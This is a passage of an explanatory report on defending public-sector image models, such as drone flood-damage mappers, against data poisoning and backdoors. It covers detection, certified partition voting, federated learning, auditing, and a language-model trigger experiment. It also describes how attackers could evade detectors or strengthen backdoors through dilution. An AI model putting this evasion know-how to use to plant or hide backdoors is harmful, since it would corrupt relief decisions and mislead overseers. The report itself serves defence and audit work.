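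The method always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues had most success with training a new model without one group and then using it to label the images in that group. The new model's labels matched the recorded ones for at most 5% of the images in poisoned groups, compared with 57% to 100% in clean groups. Comparing the sizes of the two groups is quicker. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned images usually formed a small group of their own.

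Chen and colleagues also arranged each group's images as thumbnails in a mosaic. For one group labelled as speed-limit signs, the mosaic showed stop signs with a yellow note stuck to them. At 100 thumbnails per sheet, the 543 flagged images from the earlier example would fit on six sheets. A reviewer would spot a shared object or a wrong label much more easily on these sheets than in separate files, though faint changes would not be visible at that size.

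### Combining the two checks

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined both methods. Each image gets half its score from its spectral rank within the class and half from whether clustering flags it. Clustering flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. Tamang tested the combination on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, so the study's main evidence is medical and none of it is aerial. The trigger was a white square, and the poisoned images carried wrong labels. These are averages over five training runs:

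| Images and poisoning rate | Backdoor success rate | Spectral score, area under the curve | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined score, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
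| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

In the last row, both methods failed although the backdoor worked almost perfectly. The attack had moved 5,000 mislabelled images into a class with 5,000 genuine ones, so half of the class was poisoned. Tamang thinks this probably exceeded the 35% limit and stopped clustering from flagging anything, but doesn't explain why the spectral method failed. The formula suggests that its scores can't separate two groups of equal size. If half the images lie at 0 and half at 12, the average is 6 and both groups score 36.

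A person could easily have caught this attack, because anyone who opened ten random images from that class would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. Clustering complements human inspection because it can find a small poisoned group that inspectors would probably miss.

In the one run that Tamang describes, clustering alone found every poisoned X-ray without a false alarm. Requiring both methods to agree, which could reduce false alarms in other cases, cut the detection rate to 61.7%. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering raised no false alarms in three of five training runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang found no explanation for the difference. An agency could repeat the training with different random starting numbers before it acts on a large group of flags.

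Both methods sort images by label, which is hard to do for object detectors because one aerial photograph can contain boxes for several classes. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing defences for classifiers assume one label per image and don't transfer to detectors. Good results on X-rays are therefore weak evidence that an agency could clean the training data of a vehicle-counting model.

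### Rare scenes and informed attackers

In the earlier example, automatically deleting all 543 flagged images would save reviewers time and leave only five poisoned images in the dataset, but it would also remove 5% of the genuine data. The false alarms are not spread evenly across the genuine images, because all these methods except SAGE look for images that differ from the majority. Those include many of the scenes most important for training a damage model.

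Suppose the 10,000 images include 100 of damaged mobile homes, and the detector flags 60 of them because they look different from the other damaged homes. Deleting those 60 would leave the model with 40 examples, much as if an insider had removed them. If the agency cleaned its test images with the same detector, the test would also lose most of these homes and might not reveal that the model had become worse at assessing them. Setting flagged images aside and counting them by building type, district and source before deciding whether to delete them is safer. If most of them show mobile homes from many different flights, the detector is probably reacting to how the homes look. If they come from one contributor, the agency has a better reason to suspect poisoning.

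Confirmed poisoned images can be relabeled instead of deleted. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned images of digits their correct labels and trained the model further, which reduced its error rate on a mix of poisoned and clean images from about 33% to below 2%. Relabeling keeps the genuine scene in the training set and teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed with the detector in mind. An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to make poisoned images that it won't flag. Chen and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because the attacker would have to imitate the target class's features without controlling the network that the developer trains. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels. The researchers ran the check only on the class that contained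 the poisoned images, of which there were 100. It flagged 135 images in that class, but in most tests none of those were poisoned.

SAGE's developers consider a more varied set of poisoned images the most fundamental threat to their method, because the known examples would no longer resemble the rest. They haven't tested this. Variety might also make each poisoned image less effective, so the attacker could need more of them.

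An agency can make evasion harder by keeping its thresholds and verified examples secret and by using checks that rely on different kinds of evidence. For example, a poisoned image with ordinary features may still come from an unusual account or lack a valid signature.

### Models bought without their training data

An agency that buys a finished model often can't inspect the training images. Some methods instead search for a small pattern that changes the model's answers. ODSCAN adapts this search to object detectors. *ODPure* (2026) is for buyers who can only submit images to the detector and receive bounding boxes. It is meant to neutralise a possible trigger in each new image while leaving normal detection intact.

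A semantic backdoor responds to a natural kind of image that the buyer wouldn't normally test, such as a picture of fruit given to a model that recognises animals. Searching for a small pattern doesn't help here because the backdoor doesn't use one. To detect such backdoors, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) propose in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that a public authority pose as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models.

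The authority chooses a dataset and a training recipe. On its own computers, it trains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors. It then orders a model from the company, to be trained on the same data with the same recipe, and compares that model's raw scores for a set of images with those of the clean models. Even clean models differ a little because training starts from random numbers, so the authority uses its 28 models to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

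The researchers tested the method by classifying each of the 28 models using the other 27. On CIFAR-10 and a set of ten kinds of everyday object, the method classified 26 of the 28 correctly by comparing the models on ordinary test photographs. It classified all 28 correctly when the models had also been trained to resist small changes to their inputs. Without that extra training, results were weaker on photographs of dog breeds (20 of 28) and faces (21 of 28).

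Berta and colleagues also simulated a company that knows the detection method. The company first trains a clean model, then trains a backdoored one to give similar raw scores on normal images. In a mixed test that included some of these models, the authority did best with images it generated to expose a backdoor, classifying 43 of 50 models correctly. If one company in 100 inserted backdoors and the method was right 86% of the time for both honest and dishonest companies, the authority would wrongly accuse about 14 of the 99 honest ones. A company that cut costs by training for less time than agreed could also fail the test.

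The preparation takes about 100 times the resources of training one model, although the authority can reuse it while the test remains secret. The method tests the company's conduct on only one order, so a company could behave honestly on that order and insert a backdoor into the next customer's model. The method also can't check a model built on the company's private data, because the authority can't train clean models for comparison.

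An attacker might also try to make a trigger work like a digital signature, so that only someone with a secret key could produce it and a defender could never work out the rule. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this is impossible when the rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

The argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if input x satisfies the trigger rule and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples whose labels follow V. Define

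h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in the model trained on S responds to x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs, so the attacker's training procedure learns the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as well. It also follows that poisoning can't install a rule that no practical method can learn.

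Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. In one experiment, the trigger was a high value in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed at chance, about 50%.

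The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender has full access to the model and enough labelled examples with and without the trigger, which an agency with a newly bought model would not have. It could be useful after an incident. If inspectors had collected many photographs in which a certain object made damage disappear from the results, the agency could train a filter to recognise the trigger in new images. The proof doesn't cover a supplier who writes the rule directly into the model's weights, and Kaneko cites earlier research that built cryptographic backdoors this way.

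## Training methods that tolerate corrupted data

Detection leaves some poisoned images behind, and deleting everything suspicious would remove many of the rare scenes that a damage model needs. Some training methods avoid this problem by limiting how far a few false examples can change the result, without trying to find them.

The simplest of these methods work on a list of numbers. They include the median, used earlier to compare neighbouring thermometers, and the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Suppose five river gauges on a short stretch of water read 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres, and somebody changes the last reading to 9.0. The mean rises from 1.2 to 2.72 metres, but the median and the trimmed mean both stay at 1.2.

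If the attacker also changes the 1.3 to 9.0, one false reading remains after trimming and the trimmed mean rises to 3.77. The median is still 1.2. A single false reading can shift the median slightly. If the attacker changes only the 1.0 to 9.0, the median moves to 1.3. No single false reading, however extreme, can move it further than that.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partition voting applies the same idea to whole models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training images into separate parts and trains one model on each. Every model then labels a new image, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

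The guarantee depends on how the software splits the images. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using a number computed from the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an added image lands in one part and leaves the others unchanged. If the software instead assigned images in order, one extra image at the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every model. The developer also fixes the random starting numbers and the training order of the images, so the models for the other parts come out the same. One added or removed image can therefore change at most one vote, however the attacker designed it.

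A changed vote narrows the gap between the top two labels by at most two, because the leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives any number of changes up to

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a house, with 180 for "damaged" and 70 for "undamaged". The gap is 110, so 55 added images could at worst produce a tie of 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi give ties to the label with the lower number, so the answer stays "damaged" with up to 55 added images if "damaged" is label 0, and with up to 54 if "undamaged" is label 0.

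Altering an existing image counts as two changes, since the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be assigned to another. The same vote can therefore withstand only 27 altered images. If the split depends on the picture alone, changing a label counts as only one change because the image stays in the same part.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the 180 to 70 vote was on the picture with the trigger in it. An agency can calculate the guarantee from data that may already be poisoned, because it applies to removing training images as well as adding them. If an attacker added at most 55 of the training images, the models would have given the same answer without them.

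Guarantees for single homes also limit how far an attacker can change a total. In the flooded county from the earlier example, the worst-hit district has 220 flags. If 190 of them rest on votes that survive 55 changes, an attacker who adds 55 images can't push the district below 190 flags, wherever those images land.

### The cost in accuracy

With 10,000 training images split among 250 models, each model trains on only 40. If the set includes 100 images of damaged mobile homes, about two-thirds of the models will train on none of them. A large majority of the models might then classify a wrecked mobile home as undamaged, and the wide margin would strongly guarantee that poisoning a few images could not change that wrong answer.

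Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on three standard image sets. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer:

| Training images | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
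| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among weak models works well. On the harder datasets, adding models eventually weakened the guarantee as well as the accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree more and the vote gap between the top labels shrinks. An ordinary model in the SAGE tests scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10, nearly 40 points higher than the 250-model vote, which protected against five changes in 50,000 training images. The county's models would have about as little to learn from, also 20 images per class, although two classes are easier to tell apart than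 ten.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used smaller networks as the parts of the training data shrank. On 1.28 million small photographs, training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Labelling 50,000 pictures took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14, a delay that would matter little in a damage survey.

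An agency could also use fewer models and accept a weaker guarantee. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), a vote among 15 models kept targeted errors below 1% when up to 15% of the data were poisoned, but errors reached 28% at a poisoning rate of 40%. Accuracy stayed around 80%. A vote among 15 models can never guarantee protection against more than seven changes to the training data, so most of this protection came from models that happened to work despite the false examples in their own part of the data.

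### Recent guarantees for images

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if its models learn efficiently from few examples. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture, but it suggests improving how models learn from small parts of the training data rather than how their votes are counted.

Levine and Feizi tested a version that first trains a network on all the pictures without labels, then gives each voting model only the labels from its own part of the data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.65% to 90.33%, and predictions for half of the test images could withstand 124 false labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.02% and half of the predictions could withstand 392. This version would suit an agency worried about a dishonest labeller, but it protects only against false labels and assumes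 that the pictures are genuine. CLARKE's annotators labelled about 167 buildings each, which is more than the 124 false labels tolerated with 250 models but well under the 392 tolerated with 1,000.

Splitting the training data into many parts may not always be necessary. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each model, instead of assuming that one is enough, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. In one CIFAR-10 test, 10 models tolerated a median of 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. Both figures are below Levine and Feizi's 392, and the calculation is exact only for networks of infinite width.

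The highest guaranteed accuracy comes from very small tasks. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and text, to sort photographs into five classes with ten examples of each. For each class, the method measures the distance between a new picture's features and those of the ten examples, drops the four largest and four smallest distances, and averages the remaining two. It also compares the picture with the class name, which a poisoned example can't change.

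With three of the 50 examples poisoned, 96%, 92% and 84% of answers on three image sets were correct and guaranteed, compared with 60% to 66% for partition voting. With five poisoned, neither method gave any correct and guaranteed answers, since an attacker could then corrupt half of one class. Each percentage comes from only 50 test pictures, and the 92% fell to 85% in a test with 500. The guarantee assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP itself.

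In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the training images, with random noise added. In a test of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, more than 45% of answers were correct and guaranteed to withstand a backdoor attack that poisoned 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could guarantee no answers when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. But the test required training 10,000 models, and the guarantee covers only very faint triggers. The attacker's total change to an image can be no larger than turning one black pixel white, a limit that the white squares in the aerial experiments would far exceed.

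Agencies that adjust an existing model may find *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) more relevant. It calculates guarantees for a single model during training. In one test, a medical image classifier was trained further to recognise an additional eye condition. About 600 mislabelled images per batch of 6,000 lowered the guaranteed accuracy to that of the original model. With more mislabelled images than that, an agency would have no guarantee that the extra training had helped.

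None of these tests used aerial images. On present evidence, a guarantee is realistic for a simple task with good pretrained features and a few false labels, but not for a detector that must find small vehicles from the air.

### Drones that share what they learn

In federated learning, each drone trains a model on its own photographs and shares only an update, a list of changes to the model's adjustable numbers. The drones don't have to send their photographs, but nobody else can inspect the data behind an update.

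In the basic version, a server averages the updates with equal weight, so a single bad participant can move the average to any value by sending a large enough update. Suppose nine honest drones would raise one of the model's numbers by an average of 0.1. If a tenth drone sends −5.9, the average becomes −0.5.

In robust averaging, the server replaces the mean of the proposed changes with a median or trimmed mean, calculated separately for each number. In the example, the median would stay near 0.1. Another rule, Krum, selects the one update closest to its neighbours. However, *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that newer attacks use updates that look plausible. A drone could stay just inside the honest range for every number and still shift millions of them slightly in a harmful direction. An honest drone can also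 look like an outlier if it was the only one to photograph a flooded district.

Robust averaging can still help considerably against cruder attacks. *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) simulates a swarm in which malicious drones send poisoned updates and false positions. The collision rate exceeded 40% with plain averaging but stayed at or below 6% with a system that combined robust averaging with regional groups of drones. The groups limit how far one drone's influence can spread, so robust averaging accounts for only part of the improvement.

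In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) tested defences against backdoors that attackers had disguised as ordinary updates. They simulated 200 drones, 40 of them malicious, and poisoned 30% of the data on each malicious drone. Krum and two similar methods largely failed. The attack was sometimes more successful with these methods than with no defence, because they misclassified malicious drones as honest.

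TASER rewrites each update as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Huang and Yang noticed that disguised attacks concentrate much of their strength in the middle frequencies. Each drone therefore ranks the waves by how strong and consistent they are across batches of its own photographs, keeps the highest-ranked ones and requests only those from its neighbours. Keeping 10% of the waves cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 15% and reduced accuracy by about 5%. Keeping 30% left part of the backdoor working, while keeping 5% severely damaged the model.

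TASER kept the attack success rate below 20% on both CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, a clear improvement on the older methods. However, the simulation contained no aerial images. Both attacks also predate TASER, so an attacker who knows how it ranks the waves might do better.

### Adding clean data

Another common suggestion is to dilute poisoned data with more clean data. Earlier experiments suggested that this helps against bias towards one group but does little against a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger.

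Their image test used a small network that could already recognize handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as "7". After they added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%, although the poisoning rate had fallen from 20% to about 4%. Without the patch, the network made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time.

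The poisoned pictures alone gave the network two possible explanations for the label "7": the patch, or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The clean pictures ruled out the shapes. Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead didn't rule them out, and the figure fell to 6.2%. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity between the clean and poisoned examples, q, is 1 for the same kind of task and 0 for an unrelated one. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises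 it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The poisoned examples all contained the name Michael and were lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer only in German. Training a new model on these examples alone had no visible effect, but with 100,000 clean lists added, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name.

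In the image experiments, the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4 even without the extra clean data, so dilution spread an existing backdoor to other digits rather than creating one. The experiments used small models, and the language models still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in one case. Very heavy dilution weakened the effect again.

The kind of clean data matters more than the amount. Suppose a contractor's images teach a model to label damaged roofs as undamaged when they have solar panels. Adding thousands of correctly labelled images of roofs without panels could strengthen the model's association between panels and the "undamaged" label. Correctly labelled images of damaged roofs with panels would weaken it, but the agency doesn't know the trigger, so it would have to collect images of a wide enough variety of roofs to include them. Testing the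 contractor's images on their own could also miss a backdoor that appears only after the agency combines them with its other data.

### False majorities and the wrong unit

Medians, trimmed means and votes all depend on most of the relevant data being sound. If a supplier has mislabelled most of the damaged mobile homes, most parts of the training data will contain more false examples of these homes than true ones. The 250 models might then vote 240 to 10 that a damaged home is "undamaged", and that wrong answer would be guaranteed to withstand about 115 changes to the training data.

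Attackers who are a minority overall can also make up half or more of a training round by chance. Only a fifth of the drones in the TASER simulation were malicious, but each round used ten drones chosen at random. At least five of the ten would be malicious in about three of the 100 rounds, and a median offers no protection in those rounds.

A guarantee can also be correct but use the wrong unit. Levine and Feizi count corrupted images, but someone who tampers with a drone may corrupt every image from a flight. Suppose the 10,000 training images come from 100 flights of 100 images each. If the software splits them image by image, one corrupted flight could affect as many as 100 of the 250 models, and a guarantee that covers 55 corrupted images doesn't cover even one such flight. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to such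 cases by calculating how many parts a single corrupted object can affect.

The agency could instead keep each flight together and train 50 models on two flights each. If the same share of models, 72%, answer "damaged", the vote is 36 to 14, and the result holds with up to 11 corrupted flights, or 1,100 images, again assuming that "damaged" wins ties. But each model would train on only two neighbourhoods and might be less accurate elsewhere. The flight numbers must also be trustworthy, because an attacker who can invent them could spread false images across all 50 training sets. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that splits the data by date, for cases where an attacker has access for only a few weeks.

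Even a flight may be too small a unit. If one contractor flew 30 of the 100 flights, a dishonest employee there could affect up to 30 models, more than the 11 that the guarantee allows. Splitting by contractor would solve this, but with three contractors the agency could train only three models, and an answer would be guaranteed against one corrupted contractor only if all three agreed.

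## Auditing a public analytics programme

A guarantee against 11 corrupted flights is of little use to an agency that can't tell which flight each image came from. An audit can trace images to their flights, and it can also find poisoning that detectors and training methods have missed. An agency's own staff can do most of the audit if they don't report to the people who run the model.

### Data sources, decisions and suppliers

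The auditors begin by listing every data source, who can change it and which decision it affects. For the flooded county from the earlier example, the list might start like this:

| Data source | Who can change it | Use | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone photographs of this flood | Pilots, data manager, storage administrators | Analysis now, training later | Relief money |
| Labels from earlier floods | Labelling contractor, platform administrators | Training | Relief money |
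| Building outlines | Map volunteers, map supplier | Analysis | Which homes the model assesses at all |
| Residents' photographs | Anyone | Analysis, possibly training | Where crews go first |

US federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, but an auditor still has to find the data behind each use. The 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and the totals depend heavily on how agencies report. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed mainly to a change in what it reported.

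The next step is to ask suppliers for evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests asking drone vendors whether an independent party has analysed the drone's vulnerabilities, how the drone limits the effects of false satellite signals, whether it encrypts images and whether it connects to a cloud platform. These questions cover capture and transmission well, but none of the Centre's vendor questions concerns training data. Its guidance includes only two sentences on data poisoning, noting that attackers can corrupt training data and that this can lead to faulty decisions.

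The Centre recommends asking for a list of all software components, and an auditor can ask for a similar list of datasets and pretrained models. The Centre also recommends asking whether the customer can reverse a software update. An auditor can likewise ask whether the agency can go back to an earlier version of the model, which will matter a great deal if it has to withdraw a poisoned one.

Software security paperwork doesn't show whether training data has been poisoned. US agencies may still have suppliers attest to secure development on a government form, but no longer have to, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Memoranda*. They may also require by contract a list of software components, which could reveal a dangerous code package but not 50 mislabelled photographs. The April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, from the White House's Office of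 Management and Budget (OMB), is more relevant. Its points on buying AI include documenting where training data came from and making sure that vendors don't train on the test data.

A supplier's description of its quality control is weak evidence. The auditor should pick ten training images and ask for the original files, the signatures, the labellers' identities and the dates of any changes. A supplier that needs three weeks to find them, or can't find them at all, would probably struggle to trace a real attack.

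### From a published figure to the raw files

The auditor then picks some published figures at random and traces each one back to its source data. A relief payment, for example, leads to an address, a flag, a version of the model, a section of the orthomosaic and finally the photographs from a particular flight. At each step the auditor checks that the files match their recorded hashes and that someone else could repeat the calculation.

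Tracing a published result back to its source data never leads to a deleted photograph or a home missing from the map. The auditor therefore also picks some entries from the flight logs and some addresses from the property register, and traces them forward to the published result.

Auditors can check a map only if the agency has kept the files behind it. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how federal agencies should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. Agencies may dispose of those records only under an approved schedule. But using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency that wants an auditable map should therefore decide in advance to keep the model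 version, settings and source images used to make it.

Auditors also need to sample the training images. If a share p of the images is poisoned and the auditor opens n at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Each image has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are clean. For a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned image, n is roughly three divided by p. That assumes the reviewer recognises the image as poisoned. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the poisoned images they open, p × r replaces p in the formula. In the experiment with professional annotators described earlier, r was less than 14% for subtle changes with correct labels:

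| Poisoning rate | Images needed if reviewers recognise all poisoned ones | Images needed if they recognise 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 427 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,139 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4,279 |

If a reviewer opens 600 images out of 10,000, would have recognised any false label, and finds none, the poisoning rate is probably below 0.5%. The dataset could still contain up to 50 poisoned images, which has been enough to create a backdoor in some laboratory experiments.

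Sampling works much better against bias, because the attacker has to concentrate the false examples. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 images show mobile homes, half of them damaged, and an attacker has relabelled 50 of the damaged ones as undamaged. The poisoning rate is 0.5% for the whole set but 25% for mobile homes, so an auditor who opens 11 random images of mobile homes has a 96% chance of seeing a false label. Auditors should draw separate samples for each common building type, and also for each labeller and contributor.

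### A test on verified homes

Next, the auditor tests the model on a verified set. A pilot with no connection to the training data should take the photographs, and people who have visited the homes should supply the labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy and recall, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. The set should therefore include enough homes from each district and building type to report results for each separately.

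Thirty damaged homes from the worst-hit district would be enough to detect the attack described earlier, in which recall there fell from 90% to 60%. On average, an unpoisoned model would miss three of the 30 and the poisoned model would miss 12. If auditors investigated whenever a model missed eight or more, they would catch the poisoned model about 96% of the time and raise a false alarm on an unpoisoned one less than 1% of the time. With only ten homes and a threshold of four misses, the false-alarm rate would be about the same, but they would catch the poisoned model only 62% of the time.

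Under OMB's memorandum, a federal agency without access to a vendor's model can submit its own test images, or it can give the vendor evaluation data and receive the results. The first option is better, because a dishonest vendor with the evaluation data could correct the answers by hand or train the next version on that data. Even submitted images may end up in the vendor's logs, so the agency should hold back part of the verified set for later tests.

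### Ground checks in the flooded district

A verified set shows how a model performs on past cases, while a visit shows whether this week's map is right. In the worst-hit district, the poisoned model leaves 840 of the 1,000 homes unflagged, and 80 of them are damaged. Visiting homes at random among those 840 is the most direct way to find the error:

| Homes without a flag | Total | Damaged | Damaged homes expected in 100 visits |
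|---|---|---|---|
| District, before poisoning | 780 | 20 | 2.6 |
| District, after poisoning | 840 | 80 | 9.5 |
| County, before poisoning | 8,820 | 80 | 0.9 |
| County, after poisoning | 8,880 | 140 | 1.6 |

If inspectors visit 100 unflagged homes in the district and treat seven damaged ones as an alarm, they will detect the attack about 87% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If they spread the same 100 visits over the whole county, they can expect to find one or two damaged homes whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

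Checking all ten districts this way takes 1,000 visits, or about 333 hours at 20 minutes each. A county that doesn't have the staff time could start with the districts where the model's flags don't match water-level records or insurance claims. It should still check a few districts at random, since an attacker may know which records the county compares.

The visits also give an estimate of the number of missed homes. If 10 of 100 visited homes were damaged, the estimate would be about 84 of the 840, although the true number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 150. That would justify visiting the rest of the district, but it doesn't identify the other households that should receive money.

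An insider who knows which addresses the inspectors will visit can correct those results and leave the others false. The auditor should draw the addresses only after the data manager has locked the results, and should not tell inspectors what the model concluded. It is also worth visiting some flagged homes, where inspectors may find a tarpaulin over an undamaged roof. These visits do not show why the model was wrong, because murky water or misaligned maps could produce the same pattern of errors as poisoning.

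### What changed when Chinese air monitoring became automatic

Auditors can also look for a sudden change in the data when tampering becomes harder. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) did this in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, using records from 654 air-monitoring stations in 123 Chinese cities. Local environmental bureaus had collected the readings and passed them to the central government, which didn't validate them. The bureaus could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Cities then switched to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed.

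The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so honest readings shouldn't have jumped on the day of the switch. The economists estimated the size of any jump with a regression that can be simplified to

reported PM10 = station average + β × after + time trend + weather + season.

"After" is 0 before the switch and 1 from that day on, so β is the jump that the other terms don't explain. This jump was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation.

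Several checks support underreporting as the explanation. Satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no jump. The jump in reported levels was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the government's deadline, which suggests that it didn't arise from cities choosing a convenient date for the switch, such as the start of a cleaner season. Stricter rules on how many hours a station must record didn't account for the result either.

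The team then estimated the jump separately for 74 cities with suitable data and found a statistically significant increase in 33. Chance alone would produce about two such increases at the 5% level. The jump exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

An auditor might also look for figures that vary too little. The standard deviation of monthly PM10 readings rose by about 42% after automation, which fits the idea that earlier figures were falsified. The rise in readings was also concentrated in PM10, which mattered for officials' performance because it determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide readings showed no significant change. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the figures that bring someone money or promotion.

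A transport department could use the same design when it introduces cameras that sign their photographs. If the share of bridges rated sound suddenly dropped in districts with the new cameras, but not in neighbouring districts still waiting for them, someone might have been altering the earlier images. The comparison would be fair only if the department kept the same inspection model and image quality across the switch. Otherwise a sharper lens could cause the same drop by revealing more cracks. The method needs a long series of results, so it suits bridge inspections and traffic counts better than floods, which may hit a county once in ten years.

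Greenstone and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate what the readings from before automation should have been. They trained it on the more reliable readings from after automation, together with satellite and weather data. The corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one.

Automation didn't end tampering, as the cotton in Xi'an's automatic monitors later showed.

### Marked examples on a copy of the system

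Auditors can also test whether staff and software would notice poisoned data. They add harmless marked examples, such as photographs with a small coloured square and a wrong label, to a copy of the training set and ask the usual reviewers to check it. The reviewers know that tests take place but not when.

Suppose the auditors plant 50 marked images and the reviewers find 30 of them, or 60%. The reviewers also find six images with false labels that the auditors did not plant. If these were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the copy probably contained about 6 / 0.6 = 10 of them, so about four remain. A real attacker would try to make poisoned images harder to find than the auditors' marked ones, so the true number could be higher.

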